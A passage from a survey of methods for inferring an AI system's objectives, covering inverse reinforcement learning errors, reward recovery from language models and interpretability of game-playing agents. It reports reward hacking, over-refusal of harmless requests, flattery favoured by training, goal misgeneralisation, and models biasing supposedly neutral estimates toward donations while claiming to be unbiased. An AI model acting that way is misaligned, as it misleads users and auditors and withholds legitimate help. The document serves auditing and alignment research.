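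An observer can also keep several explanations and consider the full range of possibilities they allow. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for an agent's model of the world, examining which actions an AI might take when we are unsure what it believes. For the robot with unknown eyesight, the observer would prepare for any penalty of 2 or more.

### Which errors the methods tolerate

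No model of how an agent chooses is perfect, so we need to know how much its errors matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors are harmless even with unlimited data, which depends on what the inferred reward will be used for.

For the inferred weights to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about how consistently the agent chooses. That error only rescales the weights, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes, so their ratios stay correct.

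If the inferred reward only has to identify the best policy, the Boltzmann model also works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. The robot that notices half the crates doesn't meet this condition, because it takes the worse route as often as the better one. The assumption that the agent always acts optimally tolerates no errors.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, under all the standard models of how the agent chooses, even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition rules can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. However small the error in the discount factor, they can't guarantee a distance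 below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards.

The proof uses potential shaping. Suppose a robot has a discount factor of 0.9 per step, and we add 900 to its reward for entering a certain square and subtract 1,000 from its reward for leaving on the next step. Its behaviour doesn't change, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. At a discount factor of 0.91, the same changes would make any route through that square 10 points worse, which could easily reverse a decision. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.91 sees the same behaviour with and without the changes, and so infers the same reward in both cases. But the two true rewards rank routes differently at 0.91, so the inferred reward must be wrong in at least one case.

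As in the previous section, a short list of features rules out most rewards of this kind. For example, suppose the robot has the designers' weights of 10, −4 and −1 and a discount factor of 0.9. An observer who knows its weights on arrival and steps but assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers a collision weight of −3.6 instead of −4, which is a modest error. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must then be among those that remain.

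Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also start with a worst case. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, they can construct, for any recorded data, an agent that behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but has a very different reward. The agent strongly favours the exact actions in the record, but these cover such tiny intervals that its overall behaviour barely differs from the assumed model. The researchers think such an agent is unlikely to exist in practice.

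They then give a condition under which the error stays under control. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward weights, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. This must hold for both the real agent and the assumed model. In that case,

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the divergence measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the model's. A better model then guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

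The robot that notices half the crates doesn't meet this condition. However large its collision penalty, it takes the short route at least 44% of the time, because half the time it doesn't see the crate. As the penalty grows, the curve for the short route falls and then levels off, rather than falling ever more steeply as a curve that keeps bending downwards would. So an ordinary perceptual failure is enough to lose the guarantee. Skalse and Abate call the condition "rather opaque" and object that Hong and colleagues mostly leave open when it holds.

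Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence when an agent has false beliefs about where its actions lead. The bound is proportional to the error in those beliefs, but the multiplier can be very large. It is 75,000 for their gridworld, which has five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, so the experiments are more informative than the bound.

In the gridworld, an agent can head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. There is lava along the way, and 30% of moves go in an unintended direction. The simulated agents underestimated this risk, so they favoured the goal more than they should have. An observer who assumes the agents understand the risk would tend to overestimate the goal's value to explain their choices. Hong and colleagues found that small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value. They found the same in a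 moon-landing game, both for simulated pilots who misjudged their engines and for a policy trained to imitate ten people.

These results are reassuring about mild biases, but each experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. With several unknown weights, an error about the agent's beliefs could also shift inferred weight from one feature to another.

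### Features missing from the list

Credit can shift in this way even if the observer is right about how the agent chooses. Suppose every crate in the recorded runs stood on a patch of yellow paint. The robot's true weights are −1 per step, −1 per collision and −3 for driving over yellow paint, but the observer lists only steps and collisions. The short route has a total reward of −4 − 1 − 3 = −8, so the robot takes the long route 88% of the time. If the observer knows the step weight, they infer a collision weight of −4, which is what the designers intended.

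| Short route contains | Long route predicted from inferred weights | Long route actually chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Crate on paint | 88% | 88% |
| Crate on bare floor | 88% | 27% |
| Paint, no crate | 12% | 73% |

As when the observer left steps off the list, the omission makes a wrong answer look certain. This one is four times too large.

If only half the crates had stood on paint, the robot would have taken the long route 57% of the time overall, and the observer would have inferred a collision weight of −2.3. The differences between crates would have looked like random noise. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors always give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, an observer using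 ordinary IRL may conclude that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

The method first fits one reward function to all the records. It then freezes this function and, for each run, looks for the smallest adjustments that would make the agent's actions look near-optimal. Large adjustments suggest that important information is missing. In a navigation task where the agent had a hidden instruction to go left or right, the ordinary fit predicted 68% of actions correctly around the turning point. The adjustments raised this to 99.6%, and their average size was 1.2. With two independent hidden instructions, the average size was 2.7.

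When Benac and colleagues applied their method to records of intensive-care treatment for low blood pressure, the average adjustment was 13.7 using only the time and 5.6 using all the recorded measurements, which still leaves a lot unexplained. Clinicians may have responded to things they saw at the bedside, or they may have disagreed with each other. The method attributes unexplained variation to missing information because it assumes that the decision-makers are near-optimal experts. That assumption is harder to justify for a trained agent under suspicion.

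An observer of an artificial agent can find missing features more directly, by recording everything the network receives and reading its exact action probabilities. If the robot takes the long route with probability 88% at one crate and 27% at another, and the two floors match on every listed feature, then the robot is responding to something that isn't on the list.

That something could be a feature the robot dislikes, such as yellow paint, or one that affects what it can see. A robot with a true collision weight of −4 would produce the same two figures if it always noticed crates on yellow paint but noticed only a fifth of those on bare floor. To tell which it is, the observer can paint the short route yellow and leave no crate on it. A robot that dislikes the paint would take the long route 73% of the time, and one that only sees crates better against the paint would take it 12% of the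 time.

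## Recovering the objectives of language models from their outputs

To fit reward weights to a language model, an observer must first decide what counts as a situation and what counts as an action. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and the prompt plus everything the model has written so far as the situation. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole reply as a single action.

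The second version is simpler. Each run lasts one step, leaving no discount factor to get wrong and no later situations for potential shaping to use. This suits a chatbot that answers one question at a time better than an agent that runs commands on a computer, because each of the agent's actions changes what the model sees next.

### What training changed

Many chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Without any restraint, the language model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the baseline policy π₀, which is the model before this stage of training. The trained policy π maximises the average,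 over its own replies y to each prompt x, of

R(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Under the best policy, this quantity is the same for every reply to a given prompt. If it were higher for one reply than for another, shifting a little probability to the first would raise the average. Calling the shared value C(x) and rearranging gives

R(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + C(x)

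The reward for a reply depends on how much more likely training made it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same relation, but its formula for the reward omits β, which changes only the scale. For a one-step task, Cao and colleagues' formula is similar but has no baseline policy.

Suppose someone asks for feedback on a weak essay, and the model can be frank, flattering or insulting. The reward model gives 0.14 for flattery and 0 for the other two, and β is 0.1.

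| Reply | Baseline probability | Trained probability | β × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 50% | 20% | −0.09 |
| Flattering | 49% | 79.6% | 0.05 |
| Insulting | 1% | 0.4% | −0.09 |

C(x) is 0.09 here, and adding it gives back rewards of 0, 0.14 and 0. The frank and insulting replies get the same reward because training didn't change the balance between them. The trained model is 50 times as likely to give the frank reply as the insulting one, and so was the baseline. An observer who applied Boltzmann choice to the trained model alone, with the same β, would put the insulting reply 0.39 below the frank one. That difference describes what the model now tends to do, while the log ratio describes what this stage of training rewarded.

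The comparison also misses faults that the two models share. If the baseline already flattered people 80% of the time and training did not change that, the comparison would assign flattery no extra reward, and an auditor might conclude that the model had no tendency to flatter. Comparing the model with a version from before any fine-tuning would reveal more, but it would still miss habits that the model picked up from its original training text.

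The log ratio can be computed for any two models, even if no reward caused the difference between them. It matches the training reward only if training reached the best policy, and in practice training usually stops earlier and has side effects. Because C(x) is unknown, an observer can rank replies to one prompt but can't compare rewards across prompts. This hardly matters for a chatbot that only answers the prompts it is given, but it could matter for an agent that can steer a conversation.

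Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula to train a model without a separate reward model. In the usual model of human comparisons, the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the log-ratio formula is substituted for R, C(x) cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. The result depends only on the two models' probabilities, and DPO adjusts the trained model until these fit the human choices. A model trained this way therefore has an implicit reward, β times the log ratio, that anyone with both sets of network weights can calculate for any reply. But this reward is a single number per reply and doesn't show which properties of the reply produced it.

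### Three attempts to recover a known reward

Joselowitz, Bou, Beigi and their colleagues all trained language models on rewards they knew and then tried to recover those rewards.

Joselowitz and colleagues trained two small Pythia models to produce less toxic text. They then fitted a linear reward, w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a piece of text. They used a maximum-margin method, with a heavier penalty whenever a toxic text scored above a clean one.

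Bou and colleagues also used linear rewards and toxicity, but they inferred a probability distribution over the weights θ. For each prompt, they took one reply from the trained model and one from the baseline, and modelled the probability that the trained model's reply is the better one as

σ(α θ·Δφ)

where Δφ is the difference between the two replies' features and α is a fixed constant.

Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on each of five reward models. They then trained a new network to pick out the trained model's reply from a set that also contained four baseline replies, using about 50,000 such sets. The network scores each reply and picks it with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With a perfect fit, the score equals the log ratio of the reply's probability under the trained model to its probability under the baseline, plus a term that depends only on the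 prompt. The method can therefore estimate the log ratio from samples, without access to either model's probabilities.

| | Language models | Recovered reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70 million and 410 million parameters | Linear, single best fit | 84.15% and 88.52% accuracy at telling toxic from clean sentences |
| Bou and colleagues | Seven models, up to 8 billion parameters | Linear, with a distribution over weights | 75% (1 billion) and 77% (8 billion) accuracy at telling the trained model's reply from the baseline's |
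| Beigi and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Neural network | Rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known reward |

Some of these figures don't match the papers' summaries. The abstract of *Insights from the Inverse* gives an accuracy of "up to 85%", below the 88.52% in the results. An appendix may explain the lower figure, since it reports that the reward recovered from the larger model correctly classified 95.2% of toxic test sentences and 74.0% of clean ones, an average of 84.6%. For the smaller model, the appendix gives 50% and 99.2%, an average of 74.6%, well below the 84.15% in the main results. The introduction to *IR³* gives a correlation of at least 0.89 for all five reward models, but only one reaches 0.89 in the results.

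### Toxic text and clean text

The accuracy that Joselowitz and colleagues report depends heavily on where their examples came from. In the main experiment, they used sentences that people had labelled as toxic or clean in place of the model's outputs before and after training. A fit to these sentences shows that the network's representation of text contains enough information to detect toxicity, which could be true whatever the model aims at.

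The effect of training on the models supports this interpretation. Training cut the measured probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7% for the smaller model, but only from 23.7% to 22.2% for the larger one. There was therefore much less change in behaviour to explain in the larger model, yet the reward recovered for it was more accurate.

A simpler experiment in the same paper did use real outputs. A small model completed sentences of the form "The [entity] is [adjective]", and training eliminated the toxic adjectives. But the researchers fitted the reward to the trained model's clean outputs and the baseline's toxic ones, leaving out the 217 of the baseline's 500 outputs that were clean. Selecting outputs this way requires already knowing that the training was about toxicity.

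For an audit, agreement with the training reward matters more than agreement with human labels. With the larger model, the recovered reward and the true one classified 72% of the test sentences the same way. In 14.6% of cases, the recovered reward was right where the true reward was wrong. That would be welcome in a toxicity filter, but an accurate reconstruction should have reproduced the mistakes. Joselowitz and colleagues also edited some sentences and scored them again, and two of their examples show what accuracy can hide:

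| Edit | True reward | Recovered, smaller model | Recovered, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the insult from a short complaint | 1.28 → 4.13 | 1.37 → 1.39 | −8.74 → −2.27 |
| Paraphrase a polite notice | 5.21 → 5.28 | 14.29 → 6.62 | 18.28 → 7.75 |

Removing the insult hardly affected the smaller model's recovered reward. Paraphrasing the notice, which was polite in both versions, cut both recovered rewards by more than half. The three rewards have different scales, but the recovered ones clearly depend on something other than toxicity, perhaps length or style. Most of the other edits changed the scores in the expected direction.

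Many different objectives would separate toxic text from clean text. A model might aim to be kind, to avoid a list of swear words, or to write so little that it never offends anyone. Bou and colleagues saw something like the last of these when they retrained the baseline model with a recovered reward. The reward from the first of five rounds of fitting led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And" instead of sentences. Both models in the original comparison wrote mostly normal text, so the data contained little that would lead the method to score fragments badly.

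Rewards from the second round onwards led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward had. Accuracy would not have revealed the difference between these rewards and the first round's, because a single round of fitting identified the trained model's reply in 76.0% of pairs and all five rounds together did so in 75.2%.

Even that accuracy may not come entirely from toxicity. Before training, about 12% to 26% of the models' replies to high-risk prompts were toxic. If training had removed only those replies and changed nothing else, an observer who recognised every toxic reply and guessed on the remaining pairs would be right at most 63% of the time. The recovered reward must also reflect subtler differences. These could be milder rudeness, which the training reward also penalised, or side effects of training that nobody rewarded.

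Fitting a reward to a model's outputs can leave several candidate rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the recovered reward after each of 60 passes through the data and compared eight that classified toxicity about equally well. Some gave large penalties for toxic text, while others gave large rewards for clean text. They see this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose whichever version suits the next round of training. An auditor can't choose this way, because they need to find out which of these rewards, if any, describes the existing model.

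### What a narrower distribution means

Bou and colleagues measured this ambiguity. They split the pairs of replies into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. They tracked the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume of weights that remain plausible. It fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five, which they describe as a dramatic reduction in ambiguity.

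The figure is the sum of the log variances of all the weights, so it looks large partly because there are many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal representation, a fall of 701 means the typical weight's standard deviation shrank by about 16%.

The distribution would also have narrowed if the method had been learning nothing useful. Consider a single weight. Each comparison adds roughly

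α²(Δφ)² p(1 − p)

to its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Here p is the probability that the model of choice gives to the observed preference. The amount added is never negative, and it is largest when p is one half.

Suppose an auditor starts with a variance of 1, sets α to 1 and collects 100 pairs whose features differ by 1, but shuffles the labels so that each preference is a coin flip. The precision rises from 1 to about 26, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.2. The auditor becomes confident that the weight is close to zero, although the shuffled labels contain no information about the language model. With this model of choice and the Gaussian approximation that Bou and colleagues use, the variances can't increase once each fit has converged, so the widening that they suggest would flag conflicting evidence or a badly specified reward can't occur.

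A narrow distribution therefore shows confidence only under the assumption that the reward is linear in these features and that choices follow the logistic formula. The additional rounds stopped the reward hacking and made the reward better at classifying single texts. These improvements are better evidence for the later rewards than the narrowing is.

The distribution can also help detect replies to altered prompts. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, then tried to identify the resulting replies by how uncertain their rewards were. When they compared a reply to an altered prompt with a normal reply, the reply to the altered prompt had the higher uncertainty 86% to 88% of the time. With an ordinary toxicity score, they could identify it only 55% to 58% of the time, not much better than chance.

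The reported correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty and distance from the training data follows largely from the formula for uncertainty. The variance of a linear reward is the sum of each squared feature times the variance of its weight, so it grows as a text moves away from the average. An auditor can use the uncertainty to spot unfamiliar text, but not to check the reward on familiar text.

### A scorecard for the recovered reward

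The rewards so far put weights on numbers inside a network, and a weight on the 512th of these numbers means nothing to a reader. Beigi and colleagues try to make their recovered reward readable with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The last step of their reward network is linear, so the reward becomes a sum over these features:

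R = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c

Here f is how strongly a feature is active in a reply, and ω is the feature's reward weight. Suppose a feature for answering the question has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, and a feature for repeating the question has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4. The first adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 points to the reply's reward, and the second adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. A language model labels each feature based on the text that activates it most.

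To find features that support reward hacking, they compare each feature's average contribution on known hacked replies with its usual contribution. For example, if repeating the question usually contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and averages 1.2 on hacked replies, its contribution there is 2.5 standard deviations above normal. They flag any feature with a positive contribution more than 2 standard deviations above normal. For models that had learned to write long answers, this flagged 22 features, including eight for wordy elaboration, six for restating things and five for unnecessary caveats. For models that refused too many requests, it flagged 19.

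The total contribution of the flagged features was higher for a hacked reply than for a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the kind of hack. Penalising the flagged features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused about nine in ten harmful ones. This retraining result is stronger evidence than the labels alone, because changing the reward on these features changed the model's behaviour.

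Someone has to supply between 100 and 500 examples of the hack before the method can find the features, although Beigi and colleagues write that it finds them "without being told what to look for". They acknowledge that needing examples limits its use for hacks that nobody anticipated. An auditor without examples could still read the features with the largest weights, but would have to recognise a problem from a feature's label. The features also come from the network that Beigi and colleagues trained to imitate the reward, not from the language model. A feature for restating the question shows how that network scores text, and the language model may represent the same tendency differently or not at all.

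All three studies measure success by how well the recovered reward matches the one the researchers used in training. Beigi and colleagues come closest to a real audit, since some of their training rewards were flawed and the method recovered the flaws. But if a model had learned an aim different from its training reward, a correct reconstruction of that aim would have scored badly on these tests. Ramachandran and Amir's test on simulated agents had the same limitation.

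### Weights on named values

Another approach is to name the values before fitting the weights. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrow a model that psychologists developed for polite speech. A speaker has tasted a friend's cake, would give it between one and five stars, and has to choose among eight comments such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The model scores each comment by

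U = ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre

The three terms measure how well a comment about a friend's cake conveys the speaker's true rating, how good it makes the friend feel, and how well it gives the impression the speaker wants to give, such as being honest or kind. A Boltzmann formula turns the scores into probabilities of choosing each comment. Someone who thinks the cake deserves one star might say it was "not amazing", which is informative without being cruel.

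When the researchers told commercial language models from three companies to be informative or to make people feel good, the fitted weights changed sensibly, and by more than people's weights do under similar instructions. On choices held out from the fit, the squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. Random weights are easy to beat, so a comparison with a rival model of the choices would be more convincing. Murthy and colleagues also warn that these three values come from studies of people and may not be the best description of a language model.

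They then followed two open models, Qwen and Llama, through eight training runs with different feedback data and training methods. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. Throughout, Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the method. Comparing a trained model with its own baseline cancels out inherited differences like this one.

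In decisions under uncertainty, the observer also has to know what the model believes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models medical cases and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer, to find out how the models weigh a missed illness against a false alarm. If p is the probability of illness, ruling it out has an expected loss of p times the loss from a miss, and diagnosing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm. Leaving aside deferral, a model that switches to diagnosing at 20% is treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. If the model says 20% at that point but acts as if the probability were 40%, the true ratio is only 1.5.

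Yamin and colleagues therefore ask for the probability separately, and report that asking in other ways made little difference. They found that the models were fairly but not perfectly consistent. But all the models did poorly at describing the costs their decisions implied, so asking a model for its weights is a poor substitute for fitting them.

One kind of choice may not be enough to fit all the weights, which is why the warehouse robot needed a second floor. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) pools choices from fifteen tests because no single test can determine every preference being measured.

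### Whether choices predict actions

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues fitted preferences over a much wider range of outcomes. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty and receiving a horse. From these choices they estimated a number for each outcome, its utility. The larger the difference in utility between two outcomes, the more consistently the model is predicted to choose the higher one. They found that more capable models have more coherent utilities, and argue that these utilities amount to value systems that emerge during training.

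Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such utilities affect how well a model performs. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as competitions, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked high and one with an outcome it ranked low. Judges compared the entries without knowing which version each came from.

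Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to do better, since entries written under a direct instruction to try hard beat those written under the normal prompt 76.8% of the time. Consequences could also affect their work, since entries that would fund something plainly harmful if they won beat entries written for no stated cause only 40.5% of the time. A model with real preferences could still produce the 51.2% result if it does equally good work for any acceptable cause, or if it doesn't believe that the sponsor exists. Still, the fitted utilities did not predict the quality of the writing.

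A model's preferences can predict some of its other actions very well. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ranked 72 entities by how much each of five models preferred them. The rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' advice to users about where to donate. The models also refused more often to give this advice about entities they liked less. When a correct answer to a reading question would earn a donation for one of the entities, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear effect. On longer agentic tasks, preferences made no detectable difference.

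Giving donation advice closely resembles the choices that produced the rankings, so a high correlation there is less surprising. But preferences can also affect answers that are supposed to be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate things like the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause, or in another version, that an estimate below it would. Most models shifted their estimates to some degree towards the side that would trigger the donation, and many said they were giving an unbiased answer.

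Betley and colleagues also asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had claimed to prefer in a separate conversation. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, but neither Zhou and Ackerman nor Slama and colleagues found a consistent effect of preferences on the quality of work. Weights fitted to a model's choices may therefore predict little beyond its advice, so an auditor who wants to predict how hard it will work should measure its effort directly.

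## Looking for aims inside the network

A trained agent's network turns each observation into an action through several layers of arithmetic. Anyone with access to the network can record the intermediate results, called activations, which change with the observation, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. If the warehouse robot detects crates and steers around them, some of its activations should differ when a crate is in view, and changing those activations should change its route.

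Researchers look for aims inside a network in three ways. Attribution splits one of the network's outputs, often the value estimate, into contributions from parts of the image or from activations, which shows what that output depends on in a particular situation. A probe is a simple decoder trained to predict a fact, such as the distance to the nearest crate, from the activations. If it works on new examples, the activations contain that information, although the agent may not use it. An intervention changes the activations, or the network weights that act on them, to see whether the agent acts differently. If it does, those activations affect its behaviour. None of these methods produces a list of reward weights, so researchers need further argument to infer an aim from the results.

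### Coins, saws and a value estimate

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching deadly obstacles. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't rely on memorised moves. The training reward has a positive weight on reaching the coin and zero weight on everything else, including collisions, so an agent that dies only misses out on the coin.

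In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network to play this game and then examined it. At each step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and outputs a value estimate and a policy over nine actions. Because the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is in effect the estimated chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for delay. The trained agent failed to finish about 1 level in 200.

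To divide up the value estimate, they used a method called integrated gradients. Let a be the list of activations at one layer, and let F be the function that the later layers use to turn them into a value. The contribution of activation i is

aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

The method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up how much each one changes the value along the way. The contributions always sum to the total change in value, F(a) − F(0). For example, suppose the value rises by 0.4 only when a coin feature and a wall feature are both fully active, so that F = 0.4 × a₁ × a₂. Each feature then gets a contribution of 0.2, although neither would have raised the value alone.

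Hilton and colleagues grouped the activations into a few features and labelled each one by looking at the image patches that activated it most. These features came from the agent's own network, unlike the sparse features of a reconstructed reward. One responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the agent's value estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it.

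These contributions differ from reward weights. The training reward has no penalty for hitting a saw, but a saw in view lowers the value because it makes the agent less likely to reach the coin. Someone who read the contributions as reward weights would wrongly report that the training reward penalizes hitting saws.

The network's mistakes fit the labels. At one point, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because a curved, yellow-brown background shape next to a wall activated the coin feature. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a saw.

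### Removing a feature

To test the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that later layers could no longer use a chosen feature. If v is the feature's direction in the list of activations, they multiplied the next layer's network weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/|v|²

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels and counted what killed it.

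| Share of levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent hit saws about 34 times as often without affecting how it handled enemies. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain why the other edit also raised collisions with enemies moving right.) The buzzsaw result is good evidence that something inside the network detects saws and helps the agent avoid them. But when the researchers made saws invisible to the original network, saws ended 32.20% of levels. The edit did less than half as much damage, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws.

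They did not run the same test on the coin feature. The test might not have revealed much, because in ordinary levels an agent that runs right and dodges obstacles will reach the coin whether or not it can see it.

Some attributions also had the wrong sign. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens when features appear together, as coins and long walls do at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could get that total by adding 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall. Observers who fit weights to behaviour face the same ambiguity when features rise and fall together, but here it affects what the network learns. Reading the contributions exactly would show which split the network had learned, but that split might be an accident of training.

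Readable features seem to form more often when the training levels are varied. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features to be interpretable, compared with 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. These judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative. The layouts in CoinRun varied a lot, but the coin was always at the end, so training did not reward the network for distinguishing the coin from the end of the level.

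### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with a coin at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles.

This is goal misgeneralisation. By the paper's definition, it occurs when an agent trained on a reward R earns little of it in a changed environment because it appears to optimise a different reward, R′, while still acting capably. An agent that earned little because it got stuck or ran into a saw would show a failure of capability instead.

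"Appears to optimise" needs a stricter test, because one can write a reward function that fits anything, even a bottle cap. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of the same run. The first assumes an agent with some goal and can use the maximum-entropy model to give each path a probability. The second assumes a policy with no goal. A policy counts as goal-directed if the first explanation makes its runs more probable on average. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that got lost when it started somewhere new. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, they proposed a goal and tested it against a rival.

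An agent that ignores coins still runs into some of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Without the baseline, an observer might have concluded that the trained agent put substantial weight on coins.

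A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. Training rewarded all these agents for getting the coin, so an observer could not have told from the reward formula which of them would pursue it.

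### The value estimate and the policy disagree

Hilton and colleagues computed attributions for the value estimate, but in this kind of training the policy doesn't use that estimate to choose actions. The training algorithm compares results with the estimate and makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected. Deleting the value output after training would not change how the agent plays.

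Langosco and colleagues compared the value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. So the value estimate favoured reaching the end wall.

The researchers then made the wall permeable. The agent kept running right in all 114 cases, although the value estimate peaked just before the wall. If the policy had been pursuing a high value estimate, the agent would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it after passing through. The researchers conclude that the policy pursues "move right", while the value estimate is highest for "be at the wall". Neither matches the training reward, and an observer who had read the value estimate perfectly would have identified the wrong aim for the policy.

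The disagreement also limits what the attributions showed. On ordinary levels, the earlier network had a feature that responded to coins, and coins usually raised its value estimate. Moving the coin doesn't refute either finding. But on those levels, the agent never had to choose between the coin and the end of the level, so the attributions couldn't show which it would pursue. When members of the later team tried the published network on levels with moved coins, it ran past the coins too, although these levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so more had changed than the coin's position. It would therefore have been wrong to take the positive contribution of coins as proof that the agent had the intended aim.

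Value attribution has a further limitation even when the value estimate is accurate. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents were rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When keys outnumbered chests instead, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

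In training, a key brought the agent closer to a reward, so an accurate value estimate should have risen when a key came into view. An agent that pursues chests and one that pursues keys could both have such an estimate. A positive contribution to the estimate therefore can't show whether the agent seeks something for its own sake or as a means.

### Mistakes that come from a blurred map

A robot that can't see crates behaves like one that sees them but doesn't aim to avoid them. A probe might distinguish the two by showing what the agent's network represents about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

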